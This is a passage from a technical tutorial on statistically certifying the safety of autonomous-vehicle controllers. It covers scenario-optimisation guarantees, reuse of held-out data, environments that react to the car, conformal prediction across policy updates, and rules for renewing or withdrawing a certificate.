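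If the team ran a falsifier instead, the third limit is unknown and so is the total. The 1.8% then only limits how often the driver leaves the bound or the simulator is off by more than the margin. For this more common case, the table compares a truthful sentence with two overstatements:

| Wording | Assessment |
|---|---|
| "We are 99% confident that in at least 98.2% of encounters like those we recorded, the driver stays inside our bound and the simulator is accurate to 0.3 m. In 10,000 simulated runs inside the bound, a falsifier found none with a robustness below 0.3 m. We have not ruled out that one exists." | True |
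| "We have verified that the controller is safe in at least 98.2% of lane changes." | Treats an unsuccessful search as a proof |
| "We are 99% certain that the controller is safe." | Makes the same mistake, and also drops the 1.8% |

The phrase "like those we recorded" is essential because without it readers will apply the figure to other cities, other weather and drivers who react differently to an autonomous car.

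### Why refitting to the same recordings weakens the guarantee

The lane-change budget relied on held-out encounters. After the first round of refinement, a tester isn't justified in skipping them and taking ε from Theorem 1, the guarantee that Chen and colleagues give for a fitted boundary.

Theorem 1 relies on Calafiore's theorem for random convex programs, which requires an objective fixed in advance. The first search uses only physical limits. From the second round on, however, the falsifier searches a bound fitted to the recordings, so the negative points in the objective also depend on the recordings.

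Suppose a tester chooses among 1,000 candidate bounds, each of which misses 1% of future encounters. A candidate chosen in advance has only a 1% probability of containing all of 459 recorded encounters, so a clean result for it is good evidence. But if the candidates miss encounters independently of one another, at least one of the 1,000 will almost certainly contain all the recordings. A tester who looks for a bound that both fits the data and lets the controller pass may choose such a candidate.

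*PAC One-Step Safety Certification* warns about this mistake in other work on black-box systems. A *pointwise* guarantee holds for each candidate on its own but does not automatically cover a candidate selected using the data. The paper also corrects a published theorem whose proof used the same time samples at two levels of a nested guarantee. The corrected version uses fresh samples for the inner level.

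Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, describe the general pattern, in which an analyst runs a series of procedures on one data set. Each procedure is reliable if the earlier results are fixed independently of the data, but those results came from the same data. The data are therefore not a fresh sample for the next procedure, and its guarantee no longer holds.

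### A gap in the proof of Theorem 1

Theorem 1 has a similar problem even in the first round. In Chen and colleagues' fit, each recorded snapshot has a slack too, which measures how far inside the boundary the snapshot lies. The objective adds up all the slacks with positive weights to keep the boundary close to the data.

The proof removes the slacks by writing them in terms of w and b. It then applies a result for programs whose objective does not contain the random samples. But with the slacks removed, the objective includes the sum

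Σ k_i h(x_i, d_i)

over the recorded snapshots, where k_i is the weight of snapshot i. This sum changes with the recordings, so the result does not apply. If the tester sets these weights to zero, as a variant in the paper's appendix permits, the objective depends only on the negative points and the proof works for the first fit.

With positive weights, a weaker guarantee still holds. Suppose that all recorded snapshots have the same fixed weight, that the negative points are fixed in advance, and that the solution is unique. Suppose also that a fit to N of N + 1 snapshots excludes the remaining one. Adding that snapshot's term to the objective favours boundaries even closer to it or beyond it, so the new fit would still exclude it if its constraint were left out. Its constraint must therefore be a support constraint of the full problem, which has at most p + 1 support constraints for p features.

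The average miss rate is then at most (p + 1)/(N + 1), or 0.11% for ten features and 10,000 independent snapshots. By Markov's inequality, the miss rate for a single data set is at most 11% with 99% confidence, whereas Theorem 1 gives a limit of 0.23%.

### Ways to repair the guarantee

Chen and colleagues suggest tuning the dividing point between regions on one batch of recordings and fitting the bound to another. They do not extend this to the negative data, but the same approach works there. The tester runs all the refinement rounds on one batch, then fixes the regions and negative points and fits a final bound to a second batch. The falsifier must search this final bound again, and if it finds a violation, the tester needs new data to refine further.

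Alternatively, the tester can collect *a fresh batch for every round*. The negative points then come from earlier batches and are fixed before the new batch is collected. Earlier recordings can stay in the fit as fixed constraints, but only the new batch counts towards N. If R rounds are planned, each gets β/R, because the tester looks at the results to decide when to stop, so any of the R bounds could be the final one.

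A tester can also keep *the same recordings throughout* and accept a weaker formula. Margellos and colleagues analyse a cascade of scenario programs, in which each problem may depend on the solution of the previous one and all use the same samples. If the rounds depend on at most d₁, d₂, … samples, the whole cascade depends on at most their sum d, and the compression bound C(N, d) (1 − ε)^(N−d) applies. The tester has to fix the number of rounds in advance. The falsifier and the rule for labelling snapshots must give the same output whenever they get the same bound, which requires a fixed random seed and no manual choices. Kariotoglou and colleagues state a tighter binomial formula for the same situation. With it, the example below would need about 7,400 encounters instead of 42,000, but Margellos and colleagues say their argument doesn't support the tighter bound for cascades.

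The tester can get a better guarantee by counting the samples that determined the result. Campi and Garatti bound the risk in terms of this number for any procedure with the preference property. An automated loop has this property if each round's fit has a unique smallest group of samples that determines it. Removing a sample that did not influence any round leaves the first fit unchanged, so the negative points and every later fit also stay the same. The count must include the samples that determined the intermediate bounds, not only those that touch the final one.

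A *uniform bound* covers any choice the tester could make, including manual ones. It limits the probability that any candidate at all contains the recordings but misses more than ε of future samples. If no such candidate exists, it doesn't matter how the tester picked the final one. *PAC One-Step Safety Certification* uses the sufficient condition

N ≥ (5/ε) (ln(4/β) + q ln(40/ε))

where q is the VC dimension of the candidates. For one boundary that is linear in ten features, q = 11. The tester has to fix the list of features in advance.

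The cheapest repair is to *freeze the bound and check it once* on a held-out set. The fitting process can then be as complicated as the tester likes. The table compares the requirements for one boundary with ten features, five rounds, ε = 1% and 99% confidence:

| Repair | Independent encounters |
|---|---|
| Fresh batch in every round, β/5 each | about 11,500 |
| Same recordings, limit of 55 influential samples | about 42,000 |
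| Same recordings, 30 influential samples counted afterwards | about 5,300 |
| Uniform bound over all candidates | about 48,600 |
| Refit once to a second batch | about 2,000, plus those used for refinement |
| One held-out check | 459 without a miss, plus those used for fitting |

A team with 3,000 recorded encounters could refine the bound on 2,000 of them and keep the other 1,000 for the check. None of the methods that avoid a second data set would give the team a guarantee of 1%.

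### Carrying out the held-out check

The tester should set the held-out encounters aside before the first fit and split the data by driver, so that no driver appears in both sets. Before the check, everything that defines the bound must be final, including the features, the regions and the handling of states with no recordings. The falsifier can search the bound before or after the check, as long as the bound doesn't change.

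Requiring zero misses uses the fewest encounters but rejects many good bounds. A bound with a true miss rate of 0.2%, well below the 1% target, has only a 40% chance of getting through 459 encounters without a miss. Allowing up to five misses in 1,307 encounters gives the same protection against a bad bound and passes this good one about 95% of the time.

| Misses allowed | Encounters needed for ε = 1%, β = 0.01 |
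|---|---|
| 0 | 459 |
| 1 | 662 |
| 2 | 838 |
| 5 | 1,307 |

If the check fails and the tester widens the bound to include the encounters that fell outside, the held-out set becomes fitting data. Suppose 30 of 1,000 encounters fall outside, and the tester adds them to the fit. A second check on the same set will show no misses, because the new bound was built to contain those encounters. The result therefore doesn't support the limit of 0.46% that zero misses would normally support. The new bound still depends on the held-out set even if the tester only looks at the 30 encounters and adjusts a feature by hand.

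The data from a failed check are still useful for fitting, but the next check needs new encounters. The procedure in *On Repetitive Scenario Design* (Calafiore, 2016) repeats the fit and the test until a test passes, and each round draws new samples for the fit and new samples for the test. If each fit has a 60% chance of being good enough and the test is perfect, the procedure needs 1.67 rounds on average, and the probability that it needs more than 23 rounds is below one in a billion.

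Calafiore aims to reduce the number of constraints in each optimisation problem, not the total amount of data. For 11 coefficients and ε = 1%, giving each fit a 60% chance of success takes about 1,150 samples per fit, or 1,900 on average over all rounds, not counting the test samples. A real test can also pass a bad bound by luck, and each round adds another chance for this to happen. A team that plans up to three checks at a total β of 0.01 should give each check a third of that total, which raises the number of encounters needed for a clean pass from 459 to 568 per check.

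One way to use the same held-out set more than once is to limit what the tester learns from each check. Dwork and colleagues point out that short answers reveal little about the data. If the earlier answers can take only a limited number of forms, the tester can multiply β by that number and still have a valid guarantee. Suppose a colleague keeps the held-out set and replies only "pass" or "fail", and the tester stops at the first pass. The tester can then reach the third check only after two failures, so the three bounds the tester might submit don't depend on the held-out data, and 568 encounters are enough for all three checks. The drawback is that the tester doesn't learn where the bound failed.

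Dwork and colleagues also offer an algorithm, *Thresholdout*, that can reveal more. It compares a quantity, such as the miss rate, on the training and held-out sets and returns the training value if the two roughly agree. If they don't, it returns the held-out value with random noise added, and it stops after a preset number of disagreements. Its guarantee requires at least 64,000 held-out samples for an accuracy of one percentage point at β = 0.01, so collecting a new set of encounters is usually much easier.

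### Warning signs

Some problems show up in the results before anyone calculates a budget. The tester can look for most of these signs during development, on data that are not part of the held-out set:

| Sign | What it indicates |
|---|---|
| The share of held-out misses is above ε | The refits made the bound too tight, or the held-out encounters come from a different source |
| All the fitting data lie inside, but new recordings often fall outside | The bound follows the recordings too closely, or the samples are not independent |
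| Most misses involve one kind of situation | The average hides a high miss rate there |
| The verdict changes with the falsifier's random seed | The search covers too little of the bound, so a pass may be luck |
| The verdict changes with the rule for labelling negative snapshots | The pass depends on a choice by the tester |
| The bound tightens in the same situation in every round | The controller is weak there, and the pass may depend on missing data |
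| The lowest robustness found is barely above zero | A small simulator error or a longer search could turn the pass into a failure |
| The falsifier misses a fault that the tester planted | The search is too weak, or the bound excludes the behaviour that exposes the fault |

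## Environments that react to the system or change over time

A held-out check covers encounters from the same source as the recordings. After deployment that source can change, which statisticians call *distribution shift*, and the guarantee then no longer applies. The tester needs to find out the cause, because the remedies differ:

- *Drift* happens whatever the tester does. Snow falls, a city lowers a speed limit, or more cars on the road brake automatically.
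- *Reaction* means that drivers respond to the car under test differently from how they responded to the human-driven cars in the recordings.
- *Adaptation* means that people learn how the car behaves and deliberately take advantage of it.

### A merging car

Suppose an automated car merges in front of a human driver, and the bound on the driver's acceleration depends on the gap and the closing speed. The car sometimes merges into a 15 m gap, where most people would have waited. If drivers respond to a 15 m gap in the same way whether a person or an automated car creates it, the bound already covers their response, because it depends on the current state.

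The miss rate can still rise. Suppose 2% of recorded merges used gaps below 15 m, and the driver behind left the bound in 10% of these, compared with 0.1% of other merges. The overall miss rate is then 0.3%. If the automated car uses such gaps in 30% of its merges, the rate rises to 3.1%, even though drivers behave the same way in each situation. A tester who has stratified the data can calculate this in advance.

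The bound fails in a different way if local drivers discover that the car always yields when someone accelerates. At a gap of 10 m, recorded drivers accelerated at no more than 0.5 m/s², but drivers now accelerate at 1.5 m/s² to keep the car out. The gap and the speeds are the same as in the recordings, so the bound still excludes the new behaviour. The planner therefore passes its test, but on the road the car is left waiting at the end of the slip road.

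Adding a variable for "the merging car is visibly automated" would not help at first, because recordings of human-driven cars contain no such cases, so the tester has to record encounters with the automated car itself. If the controller then stays the same and drivers have got used to the car, one new set of recordings may be enough. But if engineers respond to the new data by making the planner more cautious, drivers have even more reason to push in, and the data are out of date again.

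### Repeating the fit until it settles

*Performative Scenario Optimization* deals with this loop. A decision is *performative* if it changes the distribution that it will be judged by. Let θ be the decision, which here would include the settings of the bound and of a planner that relies on it, and let P_θ be the distribution of samples while θ is in use. A performative solution θ* is the best decision under the distribution that it produces itself:

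θ* minimises c(θ) subject to P_θ*{ g(θ, z) > 0 } ≤ ε

To find a *fixed point*, the tester deploys the current decision, draws independent samples, solves the scenario program with them, and repeats these steps with the new decision. A decision is a fixed point if another round would return the same decision.

Suppose the planner allows for accelerations up to θ by other drivers, who accelerate harder when the planner is more cautious, up to 1 + 0.5θ m/s². If each round resets θ to the drivers' new maximum, then starting from 0, θ becomes 1, 1.5 and 1.75 m/s² and approaches 2. If the drivers' maximum were 1 + 1.2θ, θ would become 1, 2.2 and 3.64 m/s² and keep growing.

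The convergence theorem excludes the second case by requiring that a change of one unit in the current decision changes the best next decision by less than one unit. It also assumes that:

- the cost is smooth and strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere;
- each sample's constraint is convex in θ and has a limited slope;
- the distribution changes gradually, so that the probability of meeting the constraint with any fixed decision differs by at most L_P‖θ − θ′‖ between P_θ and P_θ′;
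- some decision meets the chance constraint with room to spare under every distribution that can arise, and each round has one best solution;
- the sampled solution approaches the exact one as the number of samples grows.

Under these assumptions, the rounds converge with probability one if the number of samples in round t grows in proportion to d + ln t, where d is the number of variables. For example, for a single acceleration limit with ε = 1%, a tester who wants 99% confidence that all rounds are valid could give round t a share of β proportional to 1/t². The first round then needs 508 samples, the tenth 966 and the hundredth 1,425.

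The last assumption fails even for this simple limit. If accelerations are spread evenly between 0 and 1 m/s², the lowest limit that meets ε = 1% is 0.99 m/s². The scenario program returns the highest recorded value, which approaches 1 m/s² as the number of samples grows. The error is on the safe side, and discarding about 1% of the samples in each round would remove it, but the theorem does not apply as stated.

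A more serious problem for a tester is that each round's guarantee refers to the old distribution. The samples come from P_θ under the current decision, but the next decision will face the distribution that it produces itself. By the assumption of gradual change, its miss rate there is at most

ε + L_P‖θ_new − θ_old‖

With ε = 1% and L_P = 0.05, a change of 0.2 in the decision raises the limit from 1% to 2%. The extra term disappears only as the decision stops changing between rounds.

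The paper's experiment simulates a filter that blocks malicious prompts to a language model. The filter is a linear classifier applied to each prompt's *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents the prompt's meaning. After attackers reword their prompts, the next round refits the classifier to the new versions. The classifier and the prompts settled quickly in the simulation. However, the paper's printed formula for the rewording moves malicious prompts further onto the blocked side, which makes them easier to catch. If the simulation used that formula, its convergence is weak evidence about attackers who are trying to get through.

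### Enlarging the safety radius before each update

A team that puts every version of its policy on the road needs a guarantee that holds before the policy updates converge. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) provides one with *adversarially robust conformal prediction*. Ordinary conformal prediction calibrates a margin on recorded errors. The robust version adds an allowance for the largest change in those errors that the environment's reaction to a new policy could cause.

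The running example is a car that has to pass a pedestrian. A fixed predictor supplies the pedestrian's expected path, and the planner keeps the car at least a required distance plus a safety radius r from that path. The score of a run is the largest distance between the pedestrian's actual and predicted positions at any time, so the guarantee covers whole runs.

In round j, the car repeats its current policy many times, and calibration gives q_j, the radius that this policy needs. Suppose that changing the car's controls by one unit at every step can move the pedestrian by at most L metres. The next radius is then large enough if

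r_{j+1} ≥ q_j + L · (size of the policy change)

The policy change itself depends on the new radius. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues either search for the smallest radius that satisfies the inequality or assume that the policy changes by at most a fixed amount per metre of radius. Multiplying that amount by L gives κ, the most that the pedestrian's position can change per metre of radius. The condition becomes r_{j+1} ≥ q_j + κ|r_{j+1} − r_j|, and for κ < 1 its smallest solution is

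r_{j+1} = (q_j + κr_j)/(1 + κ) if q_j ≤ r_j

r_{j+1} = (q_j − κr_j)/(1 − κ) if q_j > r_j

They also simulated a drone flying among five others, with a first radius of 8 m and κ = 0.6. The first calibration gave q = 1.31 m. Going straight to 1.31 m would change the radius by 6.69 m, and the other drones' reaction could then add up to 4 m to the errors. The formula gives

(1.31 + 0.6 × 8) / 1.6 = 3.82 m

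This is a change of 4.18 m, which can add at most 2.51 m to the errors, and 1.31 + 2.51 = 3.82. By the fifth update, the radius had fallen to about 1 m.

The radius required by the formula rises sharply when errors grow. If the next calibration had given 4.5 m, the radius would have had to rise from 3.82 m to 5.5 m, because enlarging the radius also changes the policy.

(The drone study takes the largest of five radii, each calibrated for one drone at 90%. This guarantees 90% for each drone separately, but not for all five at once. Scoring each run by its worst drone would solve the problem.)

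The proof that the radius converges requires κ < 1/3. The drone study does not meet this condition, but its radius still settled. The safety guarantee requires only that κ is a true upper limit and is below 1.

### Where the sensitivity constant comes from

If the tester knows how strongly each step of the motion depends on the one before, L follows by adding up the effects over time. In the simulated pedestrian study, a run has 50 steps of 0.1 seconds. Changing the car's velocity by 1 m/s can shift its position by up to 5 m. The pedestrian moves away from the car, and as long as the two stay at least 0.8 m apart, any difference in the pedestrian's position can grow by 7.6% per step. The formula then gives

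L ≈ 5 × (1.076⁵⁰ − 1) ≈ 190

In theory, changing the car's velocity by only 0.1 m/s could therefore move the pedestrian by 19 m within five seconds. This is impossible for someone walking, and the resulting radius would be too large for a planner to use.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues therefore suggest estimating the constants. The tester runs the planner with a range of radii, measures how much the controls and the pedestrian's path change between radii, and uses the steepest slope as the estimate. The risk that the estimate is too low adds to the risk of an unlucky calibration sample. The tester can repeat a run with the same random numbers and a different policy in a simulator, but can't replay the same driver with the same intentions on a road. The tester can still compare q between stages that used different radii, since the guarantee only needs q to change by at most κ per metre. This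 assumes that the observed slope also holds for the next stage.

The theory also assumes that people's intentions always come from the same distribution. It covers a pedestrian who steps back from a fast car, but not one who has learned over several weeks that the car always stops.

In the pedestrian simulation, the radius fell to about 0.78 m and coverage stayed at the 90% target. Setting r_{j+1} = q_j without any allowance brought coverage close to zero in the early rounds. This is probably because the car at first kept well away from the pedestrian, who then had little to react to, so the calibrated radius was much too small for the closer route that followed. Calibrating only once also brought coverage close to zero.

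### Guarantees only at the fixed point

*Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) uses a simpler update. The method starts without a margin, collects runs, calibrates a new margin, and moves only part of the way towards it, for example 80% or 90%. It stops when the margin barely changes. If the combined sensitivity of the calibration and the planner is below 1, the process converges to a fixed point where the margin fits the behaviour it causes. The guarantee applies only at this fixed point, so the early rounds are best run in a simulator or on a closed track.

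The comparison method calibrates once, using the same total number of runs. A run succeeds if the tested vehicle reaches its goal within 30 seconds and no collisions occur. A miss is a position outside the predicted region.

| Simulation | Method | Success | Collisions | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles (target for misses: 15%) | Calibrated once | 90.5% | 0% | 0.3% |
| | Repeated calibration | 96.5% | 0.5% | 12.35% |
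| | Repeated, predictor retrained | 97.0% | 1.5% | 4.1% |
| Three vehicles (target for misses: 10%) | Calibrated once | 88.5% | 2.33% | 40.4% |
| | Repeated calibration | 87.5% | 1.0% | 11.03% |
| | Repeated, predictor retrained | 97.0% | 0% | 7.1% |

The improvement of up to 9.6% that Binny and Dixit report is relative and corresponds to an increase from 88.5% to 97.0%, or 8.5 percentage points. With two vehicles, the single calibration was too cautious and caused deadlocks, so repeating it raised the success rate even though collisions increased slightly. With three vehicles, the single calibration was far too optimistic.

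With three vehicles, the results depended on retraining the predictor. Without retraining, success was slightly lower than with a single calibration, and the margins settled but started to change again when Binny and Dixit ran more rounds. They conclude that this fixed point is unstable. A tester who stops as soon as the margins settle could therefore certify a margin that later rounds would change, so it is worth running several more rounds before relying on it.

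### Feedback controllers and teams of robots

A new controller can also change the errors in the model of the tested machine. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) applies the same update rule to this problem. Its feedback controllers keep a machine in a safe region or bring it to a target, with a margin for model error.

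One of their examples shows how a calibrated margin can itself cause failures. A point must stay at or above zero, but the control moves it in the opposite direction from the one the model predicts. Every run is safe under the controller used for calibration, and the model's errors in those runs give a margin of about 1.34. With this margin, the controller pushes harder in the direction the model predicts is safe, and every run ends below zero.

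In a simulated maze with 17 obstacles and a coverage target of 90%, calibrating once covered the model error in 66.8% of runs, recalibrating without an allowance in 87.2%, and the robust update in 99.8%. No run hit an obstacle under any method, even when coverage fell below the target. The 0.3 m allowance for simulator error in the lane-change budget is a margin of this kind, and the team should measure it again for each new controller.

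*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) extends the update to teams with several types of robot, each with its own margin. Robots on the same mission affect one another, so the whole mission counts as one sample. The tester can allow a fixed number of robots per mission to exceed their margins. In a simulation of six drones carrying a load, five rounds of 500 missions gave coverage of 99.93% for the lighter drones and 96.11% for the heavier ones, against a target of 90%.

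Two details are also useful for testing with human drivers. If no new margin satisfies the condition, the robots return to a cautious initial margin that is assumed to be safe in every round. Cherenson and Panagou also calculate the calibration rank with the exact binomial formula instead of Hoeffding's inequality, which lowers the minimum number of runs per round from nearly 15,000 to 299 for a miss rate of 1% at 95% confidence.

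### What each method guarantees

Cherenson and Panagou distinguish methods by when their coverage holds. Besides the two kinds already described, they mention AdaptNC, which adjusts its scores and thresholds during operation and guarantees coverage on average over the long run.

| Method | Guarantee | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues, Cherenson and Panagou | Coverage after every update, with stated confidence | A valid sensitivity constant and a safe starting point |
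| *Performative Scenario Optimization*, Binny and Dixit | Convergence to a fixed point, with coverage there | The environment reacts weakly enough to each change |
| AdaptNC | Average miss rate over a long period | Enough time for the average to settle |

A long-run average is the weakest of these guarantees for safety. A fleet with 100,000 encounters can meet an average miss rate of 1% even if it has 1,000 misses in a row during one snowy week. Coverage after every update is the most useful guarantee for a release decision, but it depends on a constant that nobody can derive for human drivers. None of the first four methods accounts for drift between rounds, so the tester also has to monitor the system after deployment.

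### Deploying in stages

A staged release keeps each change small, and with it the shift that the change can cause. For the merging car, the procedure could look like this:

1. Begin with a planner that has passed a test against anything a driver can physically do. Restrict it to large gaps and put a safety driver in the car.
2. Record new encounters with this exact version on the road. Keep some of them for the held-out check.
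3. Refit the bound and check it. Then widen it by an allowance for how drivers may react to the next version.
4. Search the widened bound for failures. If there are none, release a version that accepts slightly smaller gaps.
5. Repeat from step 2, with β divided among all the planned stages.

The allowance in step 3 can come from a sensitivity estimate based on earlier stages. If that estimate is too low, the new recordings should show it before the car moves on to the smallest gaps.

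Between stages, a monitor in each car compares the other driver's actions with the bound. It flags an encounter if any action falls outside the bound, and counts that encounter once, however long the action lasts. The monitor must process its sensor readings the same way as the data used to fit the bound, or noise will make it flag encounters wrongly. To support a claim about all encounters, the monitor should count those without any problem as well as those that somebody reported.

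### When to withdraw the certificate

Suppose the certificate states that at most 1% of encounters leave the bound, and the monitor has collected 1,000 new independent encounters. The tester fixes this rule in advance:

| Encounters outside the bound | Decision |
|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Renew the certificate |
| 5 to 15 | Undecided: keep the present restrictions and collect another batch |
| 16 or more | Withdraw the certificate |

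Both limits come from the binomial distribution. If the true rate were 1%, four or fewer misses would occur in only 2.9% of batches, so a count this low supports the claim with at least 95% confidence. Sixteen or more would occur in 4.8% of batches, so a count this high is good evidence that the rate exceeds 1%. The rule works as follows for different true rates:

| True miss rate | Renewed | Undecided | Withdrawn |
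|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 95% | 5% | almost never |
| 0.5% | 44% | 56% | almost never |
| 1% | 2.9% | 92.3% | 4.8% |
| 2% | almost never | 15% | 85% |
| 3% | almost never | 0.2% | 99.8% |

Ten misses in 1,000 encounters don't confirm the 1% claim, because a true miss rate of 1.5% could easily produce them. Larger batches leave fewer cases undecided. With 2,000 encounters and up to 12 misses allowed, a bound whose true miss rate is 0.5% is renewed 79% of the time.

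The tester can withdraw the certificate as soon as the sixteenth miss occurs, even after only 300 encounters, because the batch's count can't fall. Renewal has to wait for all 1,000 encounters. If the team plans twelve batches a year and wants 95% confidence in all its renewals together, it should renew only when a batch has two misses or fewer.

The count can lag behind a change in the miss rate. If the rate climbs steadily from 0 to 2% during the batch, the expected number of misses is 10 and the result will probably be undecided, even though the rate at the end is twice the limit. The tester should therefore also check when and where the misses occurred. Fifteen misses spread over the whole batch are less worrying than eight in the last hundred encounters, or eight at the same slip road.

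People who adapt on purpose can make the count useless. Someone who wants to block the car can behave normally during the monitored batch and change tactics afterwards. Where this matters, the test should include everything the other driver can physically do.

After a withdrawal, reverting to the previous software version is safe only if the update caused the shift. If drivers have changed, the older version's bound is also out of date, and the team should return to the first-stage restrictions.
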